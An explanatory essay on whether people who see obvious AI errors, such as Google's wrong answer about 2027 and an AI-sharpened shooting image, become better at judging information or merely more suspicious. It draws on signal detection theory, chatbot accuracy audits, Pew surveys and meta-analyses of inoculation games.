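# Do obvious AI errors teach people to judge information better, or to trust it less?

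## What would count as calibrated trust, cynicism or overreliance?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, and some of their output is wrong. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, presents as fact. A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that depicts something that did not happen. Many of these pass unnoticed, but some are plainly absurd, and people now come across them in search results and social media feeds without looking for them. It is unclear what people learn from this. They may get better at telling good information from bad, or they may start to doubt everything, including true reports. They may also dismiss the errors and keep using AI as before.

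Several older lines of research bear on the question. Psychologists have tried inoculation, or prebunking, which warns people about misinformation and shows them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real thing. Writers on law and politics worry about the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely dismissing real evidence as fake. Engineers have studied for decades how pilots and factory operators come to trust automatic controls. The answer also matters for human oversight, any arrangement in which people review AI outputs and can correct or stop them, because reviewers who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones provide little protection.

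### Two errors from January 2026

Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, reported that when a user typed "is 2027 next year" into Google, the AI Overview, a machine-written summary at the top of the results page, answered no. It added that "next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027" and linked to several sources. Posts on Reddit suggested that the wrong answer had been up for more than a week. The free version of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake but corrected it within the same reply, and Gemini 3, another Google model, got the date right.

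Later that month US immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. The genuine video was blurry, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame of it. The sharpened image is missing an agent's head and hands, and a leg merges into a gun on the ground, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). People shared it thousands of times. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor, and his office later said staff had not realised the image was edited, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

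The calendar answer should teach a viewer not to ask this feature about dates. It also supports a somewhat wider lesson, that an answer with a confident tone and a row of source links can still be nonsense. It is no evidence that newspapers are unreliable, and very little evidence that Gemini 3 is.

The picture of the headless agent is harder to judge. The shooting happened and the original video is real, so a viewer who notices the missing head and decides that the whole event was invented is wrong. A viewer who ignores the missing head and believes the rest of the picture is also wrong. Some social media users took the object in Pretti's right hand for a weapon, and PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, examined an AI version of the scene in which Pretti seems to hold a handgun. Video from several angles shows that the object was a phone.

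### Obvious and subtle errors

The missing head is an obvious error, meaning an ordinary person can see that the AI output is wrong without looking anything up. The apparent handgun is a subtle error, one that looks right unless somebody checks it. An error still counts as obvious if people could have seen it but missed it, as Durbin's staff did.

Both kinds of error can come from the same product. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Hogan was dead. Punwasi had just seen a news story about it, and a Daily Mail article contradicting the summary happened to appear right underneath. Nothing in the answer itself would have shown him it was wrong. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), which describes the case, also reports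 an analysis that found the summaries accurate about nine times in ten. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining errors resemble the calendar answer and how many resemble the Hogan one, a difference that matters a good deal to the person reading them.

Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that a language model generates text by predicting the next likely word, with no intention to deceive and no awareness of being wrong. Its prose is therefore just as fluent when the content is false. Shao's examples range from an AI Overview that treated an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact to invented citations, which even fact-checkers struggle to filter out. Seeing the bee error might teach someone to check citations, or it might teach them that AI errors are funny and easy to spot.

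### Trust in what, and trust shown how

Someone who sees an obvious error can change their mind about the AI system that made it or about information in general. Lee and See (2004) distinguish between these levels of trust in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions are still used in later work on AI. They cite research that found no reliable relationship between a person's general trust in people and institutions and their trust in a specific party. Workers' trust in a supervisor, for instance, depends on different things from their trust in the organisation. So evidence that people think less of a chatbot after a blunder isn't evidence that they think less of the news, or vice versa.

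Trust also differs from reliance. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on the output. Whether trust leads to reliance depends partly on workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own judgment. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A person may tell a pollster that AI summaries are unreliable and still use one to settle an argument because it was at the top of the page.

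More recent work on AI supports separating trust from reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who seek health information from language models, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate, depending on how they interact with the system and how researchers frame the risk. Survey answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of how much people rely on AI.

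Researchers often measure how often users follow the AI's suggestions. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they use this measure for both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ. A user who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right just as often without exercising any judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore adopts a stricter definition, "humans' ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference. Under-reliance then means rejecting correct advice, and overreliance means accepting wrong output that the user could have rejected. This excludes errors that no available check would have revealed, since users can't fairly be blamed for missing them.

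### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a source is, task by task. Trust that exceeds a system's capability is overtrust. Lee and See give the examples of pilots who left the autopilot in control of an Airbus A320 as it crashed, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. They call trust that falls short of a system's capability distrust, as when some paper mill operators refused automatic controllers that would have helped them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) instead uses "undertrust" for language models, to emphasize the useful help that an overcautious person forgoes.

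Lee and See judge trust by its resolution and specificity as well as by whether its average level is correct. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable automation. It is poor if a large change in capability barely changes their trust. With high functional specificity, people trust or doubt particular functions of a system, so the calendar error lowers their trust in its answers to date questions more than in its translations. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes as the system does. Someone who dismissed every AI model because of one answer in January 2026, and never checked again, would have low specificity of both kinds.

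*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* also requires that the system's trustworthiness *cause* the trust for it to count as calibrated. A person who distrusts all machines on principle will be right to reject the 2027 answer but will have learned nothing from it. For the same reason, a fall in trust after an obvious error could be calibration, or it could be the start of the problem *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns about, where people who trust the system less avoid it altogether.

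Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result surprised researchers, and one experiment should not carry much weight, but it is a reason to measure how readily people believe things separately from how well they tell true from false.

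### Separating discernment from readiness to believe

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s in statistics and the study of perception, was designed to make this separation. A reader might go through a pile of news items, half of them true and half false, and decide whether to accept each one. True items seem more plausible on average, but some true stories sound far-fetched and some good fakes sound right. The reader therefore needs a cut-off, and accepts any item that seems more plausible than that.

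Accepting a true item is a hit, and accepting a false item is a false alarm. (The name is odd for believing a falsehood. It comes from experiments in which people reported tones that nobody had played.) Write H for the share of true items the reader accepts and F for the share of false items the reader accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

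d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 30% becomes about −0.52. The first measure, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is discernment, or how well a person tells true items from false ones. It is the distance between the average true item and the average false item in the reader's mind, and zero means that the reader cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is response bias, which is separate from discernment and measures a person's general readiness to call items true or false. Zero is neutral, a positive value means the person leans towards rejecting items, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting them.

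Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, which gives a d' of about 1.05 and a c of 0. The reader then sees a batch of AI fakes and judges a new set of news items. There are three possible results.

| Reader | Accepts true items | Accepts false items | d' | c | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 40 points |
| Better calibrated | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 60 points |
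| Cynical | 50% | about 15% | 1.05 | 0.52 | about 35 points |
| Credulous | 90% | about 59% | 1.05 | −0.76 | about 31 points |

A better calibrated reader has learned to tell true information from false more accurately. A reader with generalized cynicism believes all information less, without getting better at telling true from false, and so rejects more true items along with the fakes. A credulous reader believes all information more readily, perhaps after concluding that fakes are crude and that any picture without an obvious error must be real.

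A stricter cut-off is sometimes justified, so the word "cynical" can mislead here. If all wrong judgments are equally bad, the cynical reader in the table makes fewer mistakes than the original reader once true items fall below about 43% of the total. The stricter cut-off would therefore be sensible caution in a feed full of fabrications. But when nine items in ten are true, the cynical reader judges only about 54% of all items correctly, compared with 70% for the original reader. Whether a shift in c is warranted depends on the mix of true and false items people meet outside the laboratory, which is rarely half and half.

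### Why the simple gap misleads

Many studies skip these formulas and subtract one acceptance rate, or one average rating, from the other. In the last column of the table, the cynic's gap falls from 40 points to 35, so a researcher using this measure would report that the fakes had damaged the reader's discernment, even though it has not changed. If a credulous reader became neutral, the gap would rise from 31 points to 40, which would look like an improvement even though the reader had not learned to discern any better.

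Percent correct has the same flaw. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two participants in a memory test, one with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the other with 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 2, but they score 84% and 74% correct, so most people would conclude that the first has the better memory.

Rating scales make the problem worse. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) modelled people who rate true and fake news from 1 to 7, and held their discernment constant. When the modelled people spread their ratings over the whole scale, the average true item scored 1.00 point above the average fake. The difference grew to 1.18 when they became stricter, and to 2.18 when they used mostly 1s and 7s. So a shift towards suspicion can widen the gap on a rating scale, even though it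 narrows the gap in the yes/no example. Higham compares this to marking essays. After moving from Canada to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, Higham re-marked a batch of essays to bring the average down to about 62%, which changed the use of the scale but not the quality of the essays. Part of the dispute over whether inoculation works depends on this effect.

Testing people only on fakes is even worse. In the table, the cynic accepts about 15% of the false items and the better calibrated reader accepts 20%, so the cynic would rank first in a study that used only fakes.

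The measure d' also has a weakness, because it is free of response bias only if the feelings of plausibility follow a bell curve for both true and false items, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly suspect. Researchers can test this assumption with ratings but not with yes/no answers. Higham and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area equals the chance that a person shown one true and one false item side by side would pick the true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

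If the false items in a test are so obviously wrong that nobody accepts any of them, F is zero and z(F) is minus infinity. Statistical corrections can give a finite value, but the test was still too easy to reveal any difference between people.

A single value of c can also hide myside bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's own views. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this bias from discernment and the overall threshold in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*. Someone who becomes stricter about pictures that embarrass their own side and laxer about pictures that embarrass the other could show no average change in c. This is a real possibility with an image like the one from Minneapolis.

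### Evidence that would tell the outcomes apart

A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to see either obvious AI errors or ordinary AI output. Both groups would then judge new true and false items, including false ones that are hard to spot and true ones unrelated to AI. They would also do tasks in which they could accept or reject an AI's answers, some right and some wrong. A third group would do the same tasks without the AI, to show which of its errors people could have caught themselves.

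If obvious errors calibrate trust, people who saw them should have a higher d' on items unlike the ones they saw. They should reject more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones, and they should be most cautious on the kinds of task where the AI is weakest. If the errors make people cynical, they would accept fewer items, true and false alike, their d' would stay flat, and the drop in acceptance would extend to material such as ordinary press photographs. If people reject the AI's good and bad answers alike but judge the news as before, they undertrust one system, which is a smaller problem.

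People are overrelying on AI if they keep accepting its wrong answers to questions that the group without the AI got right, however much or little they say they trust it. One possible cause is automation bias, the habit of following a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Few experiments have had all these parts. Most exposed people to warnings, hard-to-spot fakes or simulated aids, so how far their results apply to obvious errors such as a headless agent or a missing year depends on what the participants saw.

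## Which AI errors do people notice, and which do they miss?

In experiments, researchers choose which errors participants see. In ordinary life, people get whatever errors their chatbot or search engine produces, and they notice some and believe the rest. A survey can count only the errors people noticed. To find the others, journalists and fact-checkers have asked AI systems questions and checked the answers.

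### What people say they see

In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from August 24 to 30, 2026, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots said they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Most adults never get news this way. Fifteen percent do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and another 20% do so rarely, so the 57% amounts to about one adult in five.

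In an August 2025 survey, about half of chatbot news users said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, while 22% rarely or never did and 29% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Only 24% of these users found it easy to tell what was true in chatbot news, while a third found it difficult and 42% weren't sure. The rise from about half to 57% who saw news they thought was inaccurate may mean little, because Pew's summaries word the two findings slightly differently. Both figures also depend on what users suspected, so they can count accurate news that users thought was wrong and can't include errors that users believed.

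Among people who use chatbots for news, 59% of those under 30 said they saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may use chatbots more and so meet more errors. They may also be better at spotting errors (a higher d') or quicker to call things wrong (a higher c). The survey can't separate these explanations.

People don't seem to regard chatbots as an unusually bad source of news. In 2025, 16% of people who got news from chatbots said they saw inaccurate news there often or extremely often. In the same survey, 42% of all adults said the same of news in general, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news*. However, the comparison makes chatbots look better than it should, because most people who get news from them do so only rarely.

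Many more people use chatbots than get news from them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. Of all adults, 28% said chatbots help how informed they are and 5% said chatbots hurt it, or roughly 57% and 10% of users. About six in ten adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but a person can distrust a company and still find its chatbot informative.

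ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Among people who use AI for health information at least monthly, 56% were confident that they could tell whether the information it gave was true or false. This figure measures confidence rather than skill, and an error that looks right gives readers no reason to feel less confident.

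Some people don't know that they are reading AI output. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% recognised that they had. According to Pew, the share of adults who say they see AI summaries in search results often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, suggests that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both.

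### What the audits found

One of the largest checks on AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, all from real audiences. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

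The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that doesn't contain the claim, were the most common, affecting 31%. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that readers needed. BBC research published at the same time found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

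If one answer in five has a significant accuracy problem, a person who asks ten questions has about an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer. By comparison, the share of users who see errors "at least sometimes", 57%, looks low, which suggests that many errors go unnoticed. But the comparison is rough, because the answers date from May and June 2025, several questions concerned fast-moving stories, and each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources, which few ordinary users would include.

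Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's 2026 benchmark, covers newer systems and gives a milder picture. Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them, ranging from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The answers to many questions were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were outdated facts presented as current, missing caveats and answers that changed from one day to the next. Several models, for example, presented a rule that applies in one part of the UK as though it applied throughout the UK. The Open Data Institute also found high levels of inconsistency when it tested language models on questions about UK public services.

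Results vary with the subject and the product. Five chatbots tested on 250 health questions did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Which?, a British consumer organisation, gave AI tools accuracy scores between 58% and 67% on its questions. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results responded to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). More Americans see those summaries than use a chatbot, so many people may be basing their view of AI on one of its weaker products.

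### Which errors a reader could have caught

The broadcasters' journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. Neither they nor Full Fact rated whether a reader would have noticed the problems, but the published examples give some idea.

People could spot a few errors without checking another source. In May 2025 a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot who the pope was, and it contradicted itself by naming Francis and then saying he had died on April 21. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis, without mentioning his death, and anyone who had followed the news that spring could have seen the mistake. Other answers treated Donald Trump's return to the presidency as something that might still happen. In Full Fact's benchmark, one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

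Far more of the published errors look right. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity produced a "Key Quotes" section containing an apparently invented quotation from the city council and a reworded one from a union leader, both in quotation marks and with links. The EBU and BBC found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the answers that contained any. The outdated rules and missing caveats that Full Fact found are also hard to see, and readers can notice that an answer changes overnight only if they ask twice. ChatGPT told Which? that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone. Only people travelling on a visa need it, but a cautious traveller would expect to hear that everyone does.

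Links could expose some of these errors if people followed them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) analysed browsing data from March 2025 and found that people who got an AI summary were less likely to visit other websites than people who did not. Sourcing was the most common problem in the broadcasters' audit, and none of the chatbots in the health test gave a fully accurate list of references. Most readers are badly placed to discover sourcing errors, and even those who click may not be able to tell a good reference from a bad one.

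A single answer can contain both kinds of error. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with material from a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke about Musk's right arm. Most readers would see that the joke doesn't belong in a serious answer. But they couldn't tell that Gemini had also altered a quotation from the segment, and they would have had to click the link to discover that it led to an unrelated Telegraph video. A reader who dismissed the joke might well have believed the rest of the answer.

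Whether an error is obvious also depends on who is reading. Full Fact reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Someone from Glasgow might see the mistake at once. This is a particular problem for chatbots because people mostly use them to find things out, and the people who can most easily spot an error, such as one about the pope, are those who had no need to ask.

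Confident wording can make an error harder to reject. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini's answer called the idea "a misconception" that might have come from science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead of a planned eight days. A reader who remembered this knew enough to reject the answer, but also had an official-sounding reason to doubt their memory. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they "overlook cues signalling errors" or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own.

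### Learning only from the errors one notices

People can learn only from the errors they notice, which can mislead them because those errors are not a representative sample of all the errors a system makes. In an invented example, an old system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and 50 of them are obvious. A new system makes 20 errors in the same number of answers, and only 2 are obvious. A user who rejects every obvious error and accepts everything else would accept 50 errors from the old system and 18 from the new one.

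| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 answers | 100 | 20 |
| Obvious errors, which the user rejects | 50 | 2 |
| Subtle errors, which the user accepts | 50 | 18 |
| Share of errors that escape notice | 50% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The new system's answers are much safer to accept unchecked, because it makes a fifth as many errors. But the errors users can see fall 25-fold, while the ones they don't notice fall less than threefold, from 50 to 18. A user who judged each system by its visible errors would estimate the old one's error rate at 5%, half the true rate of 10%, and the new one's at 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate of 2%.

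Suppose the user asks ten questions a day. The old system produces an obvious error every two days, which regularly reminds the user to be careful. The new one produces an obvious error about every 50 days, and in that time the user accepts about nine wrong answers. If errors occur independently, about 82% of people who have received 100 answers from the new system will have seen no obvious errors, and about 84% will have received at least one subtle error.

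The user could lose the benefit of the better system by changing their habits. If they ask more than about 2.8 times as many questions as before, they will accept more wrong answers in total, despite the lower rate. They could also be worse off if they switch to the new system and stop checking answers. If the old system's frequent blunders had made them check, and those checks caught more than 64% of the subtle errors, fewer than 18 would have got through. This comparison doesn't show how people actually change their habits, but use has grown even though many users know about the errors.

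Obvious and subtle errors can share a cause, so the example is too pessimistic in treating them as unrelated. Out-of-date information caused the error about the pope, and it also led Copilot to report that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Someone who noticed the first error and concluded that AI answers about recent events need checking would be protected against the second. The broadcasters' results support that rule. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An obvious error can therefore be a useful warning if the reader works out what sort of error it is, though it is hard to see which obvious error would warn anyone about an altered quotation.

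### Are errors becoming less obvious?

The new system's smaller share of obvious errors is an assumption of the example. There is little evidence that real systems have changed in the same way.

The best evidence comes from the BBC, which ran its own test in December 2024 and again as part of the 2025 audit. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Faults that a reader might see fell steeply. The number of answers with no direct link to a source fell from 25 to 1, and the share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, and with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance.

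This pattern is consistent with presentation improving faster than accuracy. But the BBC used paid versions of some products in the first round and free versions in the second, and accuracy problems can be obvious or subtle. The comparison also ends in mid-2025, several model generations ago.

Users also know that a chatbot has failed when it declines to answer. EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots' non-response rate on topics in the news fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. Wrong answers had evidently replaced some of these visible failures, though the figures don't show how many of the wrong answers looked right. In the later test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories, which suggests that the rise in false answers did not simply continue.

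The sources for 2026 mostly make assertions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that users easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss plausible ones. The claim is sensible, but it comes from reporting, not measurement. The calendar answer from January shows that a widely used product could still make an absurd mistake.

Researchers could test directly whether obvious errors are disappearing faster than subtle ones by giving the same questions to older and newer models and having ordinary readers mark the answers that seem wrong, before anyone checks the facts. The audits used journalists and fact-checkers, whose job was to find every error, including those most people would miss. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. If its staff also recorded whether a reader could have caught each error unaided, their counts would show whether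 the obvious ones are disappearing faster.

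## Does a small dose of falsehood teach people to tell true from false?

According to inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, people who have seen a weak attack on something they believe, and seen what is wrong with it, will resist stronger attacks later. An absurd AI answer could serve as a weak attack of this kind, since the people who laugh at it aren't fooled. If so, everyone who laughed at Google's answer about 2027 should now be a little better protected against AI errors that look right.

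The main experiments on inoculation don't directly test what obvious AI errors teach people. Participants judged tweets and headlines, many of them written by the researchers, and most had first played an educational game or watched an educational video. The experiments do examine what people learn from a small dose of falsehood under favourable conditions, but researchers disagree even about that.

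### How inoculation is supposed to work

The psychologist William McGuire took the idea from vaccines. A vaccine can contain a weakened virus, and the body responds with antibodies that also work against the full-strength version. McGuire proposed that weak arguments against a belief could protect the belief in the same way.

Inoculation has two parts. The first is threat, a warning that someone is about to mislead them, which makes people feel vulnerable and gives them a reason to defend themselves. The second is a refutation in advance. People see a weakened example of the misleading message with an explanation of what is wrong with it, so they have a reply ready when they meet the real one. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) treat the weakened example as essential, so they don't count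 a warning alone or a list of tips for spotting fake news as inoculation.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested a simple written version in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Some participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming, and their average estimate of the agreement among scientists fell from 84% to 80%. Others read an inoculation message before the petition, and their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

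McGuire wanted to know whether a belief would survive an attack, and by that standard the message worked. But a person who resisted every argument, good or bad, would also meet that standard. Protection against misinformation also requires people to keep accepting true reports. Leder and colleagues extend the medical comparison to include this requirement. The body trains its immune cells by trial and error to attack invaders and leave its own molecules alone, and they argue that people need similar training.

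### From one belief to any topic

The climate message protected a single belief. More recent projects teach the techniques behind misinformation, in the hope that one lesson will work on any topic. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who developed Bad News, the best-known game of this kind, wrote of a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation.

In Bad News the player pretends to be a creator of fake news who must attract as many followers as possible without losing all credibility. The player uses six techniques (impersonating people, emotional language, polarising groups, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling) and earns a badge for each. The examples are deliberately funny to make their flaws easy to see. A game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game about Covid-19, covers fearmongering,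 fake experts and conspiracy theories.

Short videos serve the same purpose with less effort from the viewer. Each explains one technique, such as using emotional language to mislead. According to Maertens and colleagues, such videos have run as YouTube ads for over 5 million US users, and a similar campaign in Germany drew more than 42 million views.

The videos don't all work equally well. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three of them on 1,583 people in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*. Each video made viewers better at detecting the manipulation it described, without changing how they rated ordinary content. Yet only the video on polarisation clearly improved viewers' ability to tell manipulative content from ordinary content. The results can differ in this way when each change is small.

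### Sharper or just more suspicious?

Inoculation improves average credibility ratings, but this doesn't prove that people get better at telling true from false. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculated people rated false items 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real items 0.20 more credible. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint covering 40 studies and 85,373 people, found a similar short-term drop of 0.35 for misleading content. Cynicism would lower ratings of real items rather than raise them. But average ratings can also change because people use the scale differently, as Higham and colleagues showed, and a drop for false items could, on its own, come from suspicion of everything.

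*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reexamined the raw data from earlier studies. Of the 41 papers it considered, five had usable ratings of both true and fake news, one on the game Go Viral! and four on the game Bad News. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them at all.

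For each participant they calculated the area under the ROC curve, the chance of picking the true item from a true-false pair. They also calculated an index of response bias that runs from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a lean towards calling items false:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

As before, H is the share of true items that a person accepts, and F is the share of false items that they accept. The table gives the results for three of the five papers.

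| Group | Participants | Area under the curve, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News players, survey inside the game (2019) | 13,564 | .88, .91 | −.09, .04 |
| Bad News players (2020) | 96 | .73, .75 | .07, .24 |
| Tetris players, same study | 102 | .70, .71 | .03, .07 |
| Go Viral! players (2021) | 151 | .86, .89 | .05, .21 |
| Comparison group, same study | 235 | .84, .86 | .08, .11 |

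Response bias rose in all eight groups of game players across the five papers, although in one group the rise was small enough to be chance. Discrimination never rose by more than .03. The improvement in the big 2019 survey was statistically significant, but nobody rated the items without playing. The players also rated the same five items twice, three of them fakes the researchers had made up and two based on world news. In the Go Viral! study, the comparison group improved nearly as much as the players. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not improve discrimination when the true and fake items were comparable.

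The players became warier, shifting by between 0.03 and 0.30 on this index, but they were a long way from rejecting half the news. For comparison, the cynical reader in the opening section's table, who accepts half of all true items and about 15% of false ones, would score roughly 0.7. The index can't show whether the players demanded more evidence or whether all the news had come to look less plausible to them.

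Independent data support the same conclusion. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the work of four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada, who each repeated one of the earlier Bad News experiments, with 353 participants in all. The original had used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, so the students used 24 and 8. All four teams confirmed that the game lowers belief in false tweets, by 0.58 standard deviations on average, but it also lowered belief in true tweets, by 0.51. The area under the curve, a measure of how well people tell true from false, didn't change, and a Bayesian test favoured "no effect on discrimination" by about eight to one. One team did find a slightly larger drop for false tweets than for true ones. Almost all the participants were students under 26, which limits how far the result applies.

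Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that disbelieving the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Someone who rejects sound evidence for Covid-19 vaccines may refuse vaccination, while someone who believes that 5G masts spread the virus may at worst damage a mast. The comparison is selective, since false beliefs about vaccines are dangerous too.

### Three larger analyses

Supporters of inoculation replied with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

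*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with a stated total of 30,530 participants. A network meta-analysis compares several treatments at once through the control groups they share. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to elders all made people more reluctant to judge information true, but no better at telling true from false.

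For inoculation, though, this rests on very little data. The preprint's main comparison used 19,260 participants, of whom only 729 (under 4%) were in inoculation groups, according to its supplementary tables. An extended analysis reaches the total of 30,530, with 2,711 in inoculation groups and another 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. The supplement calls these totals data points, and the extended analysis includes tests on several dates, so some people may be counted in it more than once.

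In the main estimate, inoculation changed d' by 0.002 (plausible range −0.13 to 0.14) and raised the criterion c by 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21). For the reader in the opening section, who accepted 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, the change in c would lower these rates slightly, to about 66% and 26%. If the true change in d' were at the top of its range, with c unchanged, the same reader would accept 72% of true items and 28% of false ones, so a modest benefit is still possible.

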